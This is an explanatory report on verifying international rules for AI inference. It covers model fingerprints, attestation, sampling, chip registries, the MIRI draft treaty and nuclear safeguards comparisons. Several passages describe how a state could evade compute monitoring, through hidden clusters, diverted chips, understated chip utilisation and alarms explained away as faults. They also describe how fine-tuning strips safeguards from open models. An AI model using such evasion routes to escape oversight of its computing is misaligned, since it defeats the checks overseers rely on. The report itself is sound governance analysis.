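# Governing AI Inference by Controlling the Hardware and the Models

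## What inference is and why rules about it are hard to check

Inference is running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce outputs. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, for example, a computer in a data centre runs the model on the request and returns an itinerary. Training is the earlier process that makes the model. Existing AI rules based on computing power apply to training, but a model helps or harms people only when somebody runs it. Researchers now ask whether governments could set rules for inference too, and whether anyone could check that companies and rival states were following them. Such a rule might forbid answers about biological weapons, or allow data centres to run only models that have passed safety tests.

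### A model as a file

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. They feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. For a large model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it a little further for particular purposes.

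Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which would hold fourteen copies of that model.

To run the model, a chip loads the weights into its memory. Software cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into numbers. The chip multiplies these numbers by the weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 140 billion operations for the 70-billion-weight model. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform nearly 2,000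 trillion operations a second. By Baker and colleagues' figures, a million tokens would cost about four cents if the chip were rented at $2 an hour and never idle. Actual costs are higher because real systems do not reach full use and the largest models need several chips working together, but generating a million tokens still costs a tiny fraction of what training does.

A copy works as well as the original because the weights hold everything the model learned, and a computer can duplicate them exactly. Whoever obtains the file avoids the cost of training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly to release advanced models, notes that this lets others reuse, modify or adapt the model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the best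 closed ones by only several months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which needs relatively little computing power. Running models has also become cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, between November 2022 and October 2024. It adds that organisations without AI chips can run smaller versions of open models on conventional servers.

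### Showing what a computer ran

Verification means finding out whether another party keeps a rule. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, uses "prover" for the party that must show it complies and "verifier" for the party that examines the evidence. Two states bound by a treaty would each play both roles. The prover usually has secrets to protect, including the model's weights and its users' messages, so much of the technical work concerns ways to prove a fact about data without handing the data over.

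A fingerprint is a short string of characters that identifies a model. A one-way algorithm, known as a hash function, computes it from the model's weights. Anyone who runs the algorithm on the same file gets the same string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the weights, so a company can publish the fingerprint without giving the model away. Changing even one weight produces an entirely new fingerprint, so the method detects only exact copies. Harack and colleagues treat recognizing near-identical models as a separate problem.

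A commitment uses the same mathematics to make later changes to a record detectable. The prover computes a hash of a record, such as the full record of one exchange between a user and a model, and gives the verifier only the hash. If the verifier later asks for the record, the prover hands it over and the verifier hashes it again. If the prover has changed the record, the two hashes will not match.

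For attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. The verifier can check the signature from anywhere, even without knowing where the chip is. Attestation depends on the key staying secret, because a prover who extracts it can sign false statements.

The most direct check is re-computation, in which the verifier, or a computer that both sides trust, reruns a piece of declared work and compares the results. Language models pick tokens partly at random, so the record must include the starting value of the random number generator. Harack and colleagues think exact replication is possible but "certainly not technologically trivial", while Baker and colleagues judge that engineers can control the sources of variation without major new research. Finding a trusted place to rerun the work may be harder.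 Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

These tools work best together. Suppose a company answers a million queries in a month and commits to a record of each one. After the company has committed, the verifier chooses 300 records at random, and the company opens them for re-computation. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, a random sample of *n* includes at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If one record in a hundred is false, checking 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, and the other 999,700 records stay private.

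All this concerns work that the prover has declared. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second job is harder because a state cannot easily prove that it has no data centres beyond those it shows inspectors. Harack and colleagues think the limited number of chips helps somewhat, since every chip-hour the prover accounts for leaves less computing available for hidden work.

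### Training and inference as things to govern

Training a leading model is hard to hide. Tens of thousands of chips work in close coordination for months and draw enough electricity to need dedicated infrastructure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) gives this as a main reason for verifying AI through its hardware: large-scale computing can be detected and counted, and a single firm, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. A regulator monitoring training can therefore start with a short list of sites and owners.

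Inference lacks most of these features. Queries do not depend on one another, so an operator can divide them among many machines in many places. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that this removes the need for a single huge site with its own power supply, and makes it harder for governments to track the leading models by watching the largest data centres. Scher and Thiergart favour a proposal to group chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links to the outside. This would severely slow large training runs, because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights, but it would barely affect text inference, because only text needs to pass in and out.

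Inference also involves more parties than training. A training run has one developer, but Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that afterwards a different company may serve the model, someone else may have fine-tuned it, and other people use it. Each of them can break a rule without the others knowing. Checks on customers' identities also work less well for inference. A cloud provider that rents out chips for training deals with a few large, identifiable clients on long contracts, whereas for inference it receives very many small requests, many of them from other programs.

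Inference can also continue for as long as anyone keeps the model file, and it already uses more computing than training does. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported figure of four times as much computing for inference as for training, and predicts that inference's share will grow. Scher and Thiergart conclude that to check a rule covering every use of a model, the verifier would have to know about and monitor every copy.

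The contrast between training and inference has limits, because a service with millions of users also needs big data centres. Baker and colleagues include this kind of deployment in their scheme for overseeing large sites. Training may not stay in one place either. Scher and Thiergart, like the Oxford group, plan for developers who spread a single training run over many smaller facilities.

### From training thresholds to inference

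Lawmakers first focused on training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. Lawmakers assumed that more computing in training meant more capability, so these thresholds let regulators single out the few models that might be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart focused much of their 2024 study on limits on training for similar reasons, but noted that agreements might later need to focus on inference.

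That assumption weakened in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Its scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computing per question. Its successor, o3, showed gains from using 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in computing per answer improves such a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training computing. A model trained with 10^24 operations, well under both legal thresholds, could then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 if its operator used 10,000 times as much computing on each answer. Ord acknowledged that many methods of using extra computing stop helping after a point, though he thought laboratories were quickly raising that limit.

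Adding inference to the threshold would not be a simple fix, because the existing approach, in Ord's words, "aims to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas a combined threshold would depend on how someone chose to run the model on a given day. Ord also saw a consolation in that, if good answers require heavy computing, the weights alone are worth less to someone who steals or downloads them, because that person still faces most of the cost.

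In 2025, proposals for verification covered deployment, meaning the use of a trained model, in more detail. The UN board listed uses at inference time among the things a verifier might check, although the reporting system it described would at first cover only large training runs. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues and the Oxford group both set out ways to check inference. The law has changed less. In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU, US and British instruments and found that none of them places an obligation on inference. He also rated twenty possible mechanisms for governing it. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself and wants to cheat.

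### Four difficulties of governing deployment

Harack and colleagues hold that deployment is generally harder to regulate than development, and they give four reasons.

People use models in many places, on different equipment and for different purposes, and the same output can be acceptable in one setting and criminal in another. For example, a security specialist and an attacker might both ask a model to find weaknesses in a computer system, one to repair it and the other to break in. The wording, the model and the answer may be identical, so a verifier could confirm every technical fact about the two exchanges and still be unable to tell them apart, because they differ in who is asking and what that person does next. Operators could restrict such requests to approved users, but then the verifier must also check the system that identifies those users.

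Checking how models are used also exposes more private information than checking how they are trained. Users' queries may contain medical details, trade secrets or military plans, which citizens and states have good reason to keep from an inspector. Cryptography can reduce how much the inspector sees, but the subject matter remains sensitive, and a state that doubts the protection may refuse the agreement.

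A small amount of use may be enough for serious harm, such as help in making a biological or cyber weapon. Sampling, the usual remedy when there is too much to inspect, is likely to miss such rare use. If a company falsifies one record in a hundred, 300 checks will reliably expose it, but the same number of checks has only a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one forbidden exchange among a million. Harack and colleagues infer that a verifier would have to examine a large proportion of all use closely, which worsens the intrusion on privacy.

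The last obstacle is speed. In mid-2025, most techniques for proving that a given model produced a given output took many times longer than producing the output. Some of the strongest are zero-knowledge proofs, which establish mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing what went into it. Harack and colleagues thought that only statements signed by the hardware, as in attestation, were fast enough to use at scale, and these are less robust because they depend on the security of the chip. Better algorithms may reduce this problem, but they would not help distinguish the security specialist from the attacker, because both send the same requests.

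A more modest rule, that operators may run only models that have passed the required checks, avoids part of the difficulty because a user's purpose no longer matters. Harack and colleagues suggest that declaring the model's fingerprint and the identity of the chips might be enough to verify compliance. However, this rule would not block the attacker's query to an approved model. The declaration also covers only the chips it lists, so proposals of this kind also try to limit which machines and models a verifier would have to examine.

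## The case for allowing only known models on known hardware

A state complies with a rule against some kind of inference only if that inference never happens under its control. To show compliance, it has to convince the other side of a negative claim, which is much harder to support than a positive one. Proposals to limit the machines and models that a verifier must examine start from this difficulty.

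### Showing that something did not happen

Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a powerful AI system by demonstrating it, just as it can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks such a system. It can let inspectors into a laboratory to question the staff, but they learn only about that laboratory, and the other side wants to know about all of them. A government can also outlaw the work, prosecute people for it, and still continue it in secret.

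The same difficulty arises with inference. Suppose two states agree not to use AI to design biological weapons, and one of them opens its records to an inspector, who reruns 10,000 exchanges and finds nothing forbidden. That check covers only declared work, and a state that wanted to cheat would use an undeclared machine or model for its forbidden exchanges.

Sampling more exchanges does not help, because the missing ones are not available to sample. The verifier needs something closer to proof by exhaustion, which means listing every possibility and checking each one. Harack and colleagues suggest that verifiers can borrow from this technique, but it works only when the list is complete. For inference, each possibility is a particular model running on a particular machine for a particular purpose. The verifier must therefore know which machines could have run a model and which models they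 could have run. If the prover can secretly add a machine or a model, even a perfect check of the known ones is inconclusive.

Watching from outside cannot complete the list. Satellite images reveal the rough size of a data centre, and other sources may reveal what equipment it holds, but general-purpose chips look the same whatever computation they are doing. Spies sometimes learn more, but a state that discovers a violation through spying may keep quiet to protect its source. Harack and colleagues conclude that such methods can support an inspection system for AI rules but cannot replace one.

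Inspectors in other fields have long worked around the problem by starting from declarations, which make a limited number of specific claims that inspectors can check. They also search for omissions, which deters states from leaving things out. Where an activity depends on a scarce input, such as chips, they account for as much of that input as they can. A state might manufacture chips in secret, but Harack and colleagues think that verifiers could still roughly estimate hidden production, since money and engineers used for known production are not available for it.

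### Controlling the models or the machines

Harack and colleagues apply this reasoning to deployment. Some machines may follow the rules while "other hardware could be creating, modifying, or running non-compliant models". To prove that deployment follows the rules, a state needs a credible way to limit what the verifier has to examine, and the paper describes two.

One approach is to control the models. Regulators would oversee how developers make a model and how anyone later alters it, and developers would keep every copy in a few secure places or transfer it securely to another institution. If these controls hold, nobody can copy or change the model undetected. The verifier then knows that the model in use is the one that passed its tests, and can track its use because it knows who holds it. This approach depends on whether developers can confine a file that anyone with access can copy.

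The second approach is to control the machines that run inference. Governed hardware would report the fingerprint of each model it loads, and the verifier would compare it with the fingerprint taken when the model was tested. Regulators could also limit or ban inference with any model whose fingerprint they do not recognise. Ansari estimates that cloud companies could adapt their existing secure hardware to identify running models this way within two or three years, though the major inference services do not yet offer it.

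Hardware control requires a reference list to compare model fingerprints against. Harack and colleagues describe a model registry, a database that could hold each model's fingerprint, its maker, the tests it has undergone and their results. It could also record the computing used to train the model and any earlier models that went into it. With such a registry, an inspector who finds a fingerprint on a chip could look up whether the model passed the required checks.

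In the Oxford account, governing inference depends on strict control of hardware and "may also" depend on strict control of models. Hardware control is more fundamental because any rule about running models has to be enforced where they run. Control of models also depends on control of hardware, because a group with enough unregistered chips could train a model that no regulator has ever seen.

Harack and colleagues do not intend either method to prove anything about how people use ungoverned computing. A prover who adopts both can show that its registered machines followed the rules, but cannot rule out forbidden inference on other machines. The more capable hardware the scheme leaves out, the less this shows about inference overall, and they leave negotiators to decide which hardware to include. An agreement could cover only the most advanced AI chips, of which they counted a few million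 in 2025. It could also cover older AI chips, or even consumer graphics cards, which would add what they call "a staggering number" of devices.

They imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware, and argue that how much the other side should worry about the remaining 20 per cent depends on what the agreement is for. The remainder may matter little if the aim is to keep untested models out of mass-market services, but it could be enough to defeat an agreement meant to prevent even one weapon design.

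On this view, controlling only some of the hardware would still have some value. Only a few companies supply the specialised hardware, so key governments could track it if they chose to. With enough control, they could ensure that only verified models ran "at large scale". Tracking would miss many chips already in circulation, but the governed share would grow as owners replaced old equipment.

### The bright line

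In a footnote on fine-tuning, Harack and colleagues consider combining the two methods, starting from two political questions. The first is how freely people should be able to copy models, if wide copying makes it impossible to track what the models do. The second is how regulators should treat a model from unverified hardware. One answer is to draw a "bright line between the verified and the unverified". Regulators would strictly control where models are and who may copy them, and regulated hardware would run only recognised models.

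Combining the two controls is attractive because each blocks a way around the other. If hardware runs only known models but copies of those models circulate freely, anyone can run an approved model on an unregistered machine without oversight. If developers confine their models to known hardware but that hardware runs any model, someone can run a secretly made or stolen model in an ordinary data centre, on the best equipment available. With both controls in force, a cheat needs both an illicit model and an illicit machine. Harack and colleagues call the position conceptually simple and politically defensible.

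They also suggest that the rule may be "impractical or undesirable", especially given how widely people use open models. Both parts of the rule are hard to apply to these models. Copies already released can't be recalled, and although a registry could approve the original version, each fine-tuned variant would have a different fingerprint. Regulators would have to test each variant, find a reliable way to recognise harmless ones, or make data centres refuse models that many businesses depend on.

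Harack and colleagues write that including an agreement in their report does not mean they endorse it, and they compare part of their work to a menu of technical options from which states might choose. In 2025 they judged that nobody could yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but that five years of serious effort might make it possible.

### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country has 1,000 machines that can run AI models: 200 in data centres that the government could register and 800 elsewhere. There are 50 models, of which 10 have passed the required tests. People use models for 20 kinds of task. An agreement forbids two of these uses, and also forbids running any model that has not passed the tests. The table counts the combinations of machine, model and use that remain possible under each set of controls, assuming that the controls work perfectly.

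| Controls | Combinations left to examine | Violations that stay invisible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 50 × 20 = 1,000,000 | Any violation, on any machine |
| Hardware only: the 200 registered machines refuse the 40 untested models | 40,000 on registered machines, plus 800,000 elsewhere | Untested models and forbidden tasks on the 800 other machines |
| Models only: the 10 tested models are the only ones in existence, and the verifier knows who holds them | 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 | Forbidden tasks on machines that the holders do not disclose |
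| Both: the 10 tested models exist only on the 200 registered machines | 200 × 10 × 20 = 40,000 | None, unless a model or a machine escapes control |

Hardware control removes only 160,000 of the million combinations, because it does not cover most of the machines. Model control removes 800,000, but only if nobody trains an eleventh model, which the verifier cannot rule out without a register of machines. Adding model control to hardware control does not reduce the work on the registered machines, where 40,000 combinations remain either way, but it leaves the other 800 machines with nothing to run.

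That contribution disappears quickly if some models are already public. Suppose people had downloaded 15 of the 40 untested models before the agreement began. The 800 unregistered machines could then run those 15 models for all 20 tasks, so 240,000 combinations would again be hidden. The registered machines would still block all 15 models.

Even perfect control of the hardware and the models would not prevent every forbidden use. Of the 40,000 remaining combinations of machine, model and task, 4,000 involve a tested model performing a forbidden task on a registered machine. The controls make it possible to inspect these cases, but someone still has to look at what users asked and what the model answered. If the agreement only required operators to run tested models, the inspector could ignore the tasks and check 2,000 pairs of machine and model.

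The example counts the combinations that would need checking and treats them all alike. But a data-centre machine might answer millions of requests while a home computer answers a handful, so the 800 outside machines could account for most of the combinations but very little of the inference.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its first author, Aaron Scher, also contributed to the Oxford report. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that even a 10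 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction is unacceptable, and that a halt might need to last for decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition of states behind the agreement. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training above 10^23 operations on existing models. New training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse.

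To enforce these limits, the draft brings most AI hardware under observation. It covers any set of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

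Each state would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by saying it had thrown them away. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely.

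Sets of 16 or fewer chips could stay outside the system, as long as nobody linked them into larger clusters, rotated them between sites to avoid monitoring, or used them for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. They chose 16 as a compromise, because a lower limit would slow cheating further but be harder to enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They add that the limit might need to fall to eight.

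The limit would have to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Holding capability constant would therefore mean lowering the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years. An H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rules would soon cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, perhaps its most controversial feature.

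These calculations all concern training. The limit leaves ample room for inference, because an unregistered cluster may have about nine times the memory that the 70-billion-weight model described earlier needs.

Scher and colleagues take a firmer position than the Oxford group on unmonitored hardware. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips can do the same work whether the rest of the world has one million chips or ten million. The coalition would therefore have to find existing chips as well as track new ones as they leave the factory, even if new production soon far exceeds the existing stock. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

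### What the draft would do about inference

Article VII of the draft governs how owners use the registered chips. It requires continuous verification at each site and lists methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips to block large training runs. More sensitive sites, such as military ones, could rely more on automated methods and admit fewer foreign inspectors.

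The article also deals with the problem of negative claims by resolving doubt against the chips' owner. If the coalition's technical body cannot establish that a set of chips is free of prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, even if the verifier has not proved a violation, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power far more easily than they can determine what a running chip is computing.

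The draft therefore has a strong form of "known hardware" but only part of "known models". It lists approved training techniques, but not the models that operators may run. It limits the supply of new models by restricting how people make them, and lets existing ones continue, including the versions of ChatGPT available at the time. MIRI's *Summary* of its technical team's 2026 conference papers confirms this intention by describing the running of already-trained models as one of the harmless uses that limits on training would not affect. In the invented country above, the draft would register the 200 data-centre machines and prevent anyone from training a powerful fifty-first model, but the existing 50 could keep running for all 20 tasks.

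By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using those models, but feasible to stop large modifications. They also think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they saw no obvious sign that existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence merely by running, so they could leave out the second check.

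That judgement applied to the models of the time. The authors say that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or one that can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with "more invasive measures". They use this to argue for acting early. Limits on training are enough only while the models already in circulation are safe to run, and after that a stricter rule would be necessary.

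### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Scher and colleagues compare Article VII to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state without nuclear weapons may have reactors and nuclear material if it lets the agency check that it uses them only for peaceful purposes. Under the draft, a state could likewise keep its AI chips if it accepted supervision, while states outside the agreement could not buy any. This would give governments a reason to join.

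The alternative is to have no AI chips at all. The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which carries a version of the draft, discusses destroying existing chips or ending production. A state that broke the agreement would then have to build a chip industry first, which would be slow and easy to notice. The site's commentary concludes that this extra warning time is not clearly worth losing every beneficial use of the chips, since it considers tracking and checking them feasible.

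Nuclear inspection shows that large-scale monitoring is possible. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the agency combines accounts of declared material with visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The paper rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring by itself.

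The comparison with nuclear material works better for chips than for models. Inspectors can count chips, seal them and track them from the factory, much as they do with nuclear material. A model is a file, so a state could hand over one copy and keep another. Nuclear inspectors can also take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. A data centre's power use and heat output can suggest that its chips are busy, but they are poor evidence of which model the chips ran or what users asked it.

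The nuclear system has also survived failures that would be unacceptable under the MIRI proposal. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues regard the creation of a single superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so their system would have to succeed every time. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argued that earlier treaties show such measures "have been done before to some extent", but warned his audience not to conclude that they would be normal or easy.

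*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from the MIRI draft's consolidation of chips into monitored facilities and compares the verification methods in eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. It separates advance approval of what a chip may run from physical limits on what the chip can do. A rule that allows only known models is a form of advance approval, and a state could adopt the rest of MIRI's system without that rule.

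Governments are far from adopting either. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and proposed starting with smaller steps, such as domestic tracking of chips and advance notice of large training runs. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, but the standards are voluntary, and the president supports building more data centres quickly (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

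## The case for governing only large-scale computing

An agreement that covers only large-scale computing can leave most machines unregulated. In the invented country, most of the 800 machines outside the data centres would be exempt, and nobody would have to look for them. Baker and colleagues design their scheme around this approach, so that a verifier can establish that no state has used a large amount of computing for a forbidden purpose. They accept that smaller violations may go undetected.

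### What counts as large-scale

Baker and colleagues call computing large-scale if it equals the work of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. The chips can be in different places as long as one party controls them, so the definition also covers an inference service spread across many sites. The threshold changes with the technology, because today's industrial equipment may be on general sale in a few years. Baker and colleagues add that governments might prefer to start at hundreds of thousands of chips, since the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

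The proposed rules concern the most advanced models. A state might have to test these models regularly for security risks, filter requests once a model is in wide use, or stop deploying a model whose risks it cannot manage. Other rules might make developers publish test results, give foreign countries access to a model, or restrict models built for military work. In each case the verifier has much the same job, which is to find out what models, data and code the large computers used and then run the agreed tests on them.

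Governing only large-scale computing limits what a rule can require. A verifier could confirm that 90 per cent of a model's training data met some standard, but not necessarily all of it, because a developer could process the last few per cent with too little computing for anyone to notice. A verifier could also confirm that nearly all of a service's answers came from a tested model, but not that all of them did.

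Baker and colleagues exempt small-scale use mainly because checking it would be intrusive and imprecise. By their figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. Enforcing a rule on clusters of a few dozen AI chips would therefore require proof that nobody had secretly collected 100 gaming cards. They also see the exemption as protection against government overreach, but they concede that an advanced model might be dangerous even in small-scale use.

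### Four checks and a margin

Baker and colleagues divide computing work into declared and undeclared, which leads to four checks. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that the machines did what the prover reported and that this work met the rules. For undeclared work, it must confirm that known data centres did nothing large beyond what was reported and that nobody has a large hidden cluster.

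Cheats will target the check that is easiest to evade, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. If a verifier would catch every false report but only one in ten hidden data centres, someone who wanted to cheat would sensibly build a hidden data centre.

A state could also cheat by combining two small violations. If the limit were 4,000 chips, it could hide 3,000 in a secret building and divert another 3,000 inside its declared sites. Each violation would be below the limit, but the total of 6,000 would exceed it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

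### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that could, if fully developed, perform all four checks on its own, so a cheater who defeats one layer still faces the others.

The first layer uses security features inside AI chips. A chip with secure boot loads only approved system software, and that software can sign a record of which model produced which output. Chips could also stop working unless they regularly received permission, which would make a hidden cluster useless. This layer gives the fullest view of what chips do, but it depends on security hardware that has often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

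The second layer is network taps, separate devices vetted by both sides that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier compares the sample with the declared work. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, but manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment around individual chips for taps to capture all the traffic between them. The verifier also learns little from taps if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key.

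The third layer relies on physical sensors, such as power meters, and on recomputing some of the declared work. The verifier estimates how much computing a site did and checks whether the declared work accounts for it. This is difficult because chips rarely run at full speed, and their actual speed depends on the task and the software.

Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared work would fill that time if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. If the operator has secretly reached 50 per cent, the same work takes only 5.76 million chip-hours. The operator could use the remaining 1.44 million, equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month, for undeclared work. A verifier can guard against this by assuming a high speed, but then some honest operators will be unable to account for all their chips' time.

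The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would let employees see their employer's declarations in confidence, meet verifiers regularly and collect rewards for reporting violations. Many people could know about a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Verifiers would also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the prover's consent.

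States could set up these personnel layers quickly, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well the layers would work against a small group of loyal, closely watched staff. All three would also weaken if AI took over more of the technical work. The technical layers were further from use in 2025, and Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around them until researchers made substantial progress.

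Baker and colleagues think that two of the six layers, on-chip features and network taps, might detect small-scale use of an advanced model. Sensors and the personnel layers probably would not, because the work could fall within the sensors' margin of error and so few people would need to know about it. An undeclared machine has no network tap, so the remaining technical safeguard is a chip that cannot run without permission. Inspectors could also track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but the scheme might exempt owners of small quantities.

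### When cheating does not pay

A verification system can tolerate some gaps if they don't make cheating worthwhile. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya proposes that evasion should be "either very likely to be caught, or too small to be consequential". Cankaya applies this standard to data centres that already have monitoring equipment, but the same reasoning supports leaving some machines unmonitored if they can do little of consequence.

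The standard rests on an idea from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) describe parties who will cheat if they expect to get away with it but want to avoid exposure. They argue that many companies and governments behave this way. Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance of catching cheating, which designers can set high enough to discourage the attempt, though cheating remains possible.

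Cankaya states the condition for deterrence as a comparison. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a state is considering running a forbidden model on 3,000 hidden chips for a year. It values the advantage at $2 billion and expects exposure would cost it $10 billion in sanctions and lost chip imports. To deter the state, the verifier therefore needs more than a 20 per cent chance of catching it. If the verifier has an independent 3 per cent chance each month, its chance of catching the state within the year is 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31 per cent. The expected penalty is then about $3.1 billion, so the state does better by complying.

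If the state can explain away half of the alarms as equipment faults, the chance of a detection it cannot explain away falls to 1.5 per cent a month, or about 17 per cent a year. The expected penalty falls to $1.7 billion, which is less than the state would gain by cheating. Cankaya warns of this problem, but also that treating every fault as a deliberate violation would soon destroy the agreement. Both sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest steps that range from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers.

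The calculation also assumes that the state keeps its $2 billion advantage after exposure. If it lost the advantage as well, a 17 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Aumann and Lindell make the same distinction, and observe that robbing a bank is more tempting if a robber who is caught can keep the money. A state would still have any weapon design that a hidden cluster had produced before inspectors switched it off.

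The case for exempting small users depends on how a state's gain from hidden chips changes with the number of chips. With a penalty of $10 billion, if 30 hidden chips bring $20 million, a hundredth of the advantage of 3,000, a detection chance of just over 0.2 per cent is enough to deter the state. But if those 30 chips can produce one result worth $12 billion to the state, even certain detection will not deter it. Cankaya leaves open how much covert inference would matter.

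### Covering part of the hardware

Harack and colleagues see value in tracking even part of the world's inference capacity, and point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. States could begin with the most advanced chips, add older ones later, and adjust how closely they check each group.

One of their examples shows when a partial scheme might be enough. Two states believe that developing new models could shift the balance of power between them, but that running existing ones could not. They keep development in large data centres at known locations, and allow inference in movable containers whose locations stay secret. Each state would have to show that its containers were doing only inference, but the other state might not need to know what the models were asked. This arrangement works only as long as both states are right that inference cannot shift the balance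 of power.

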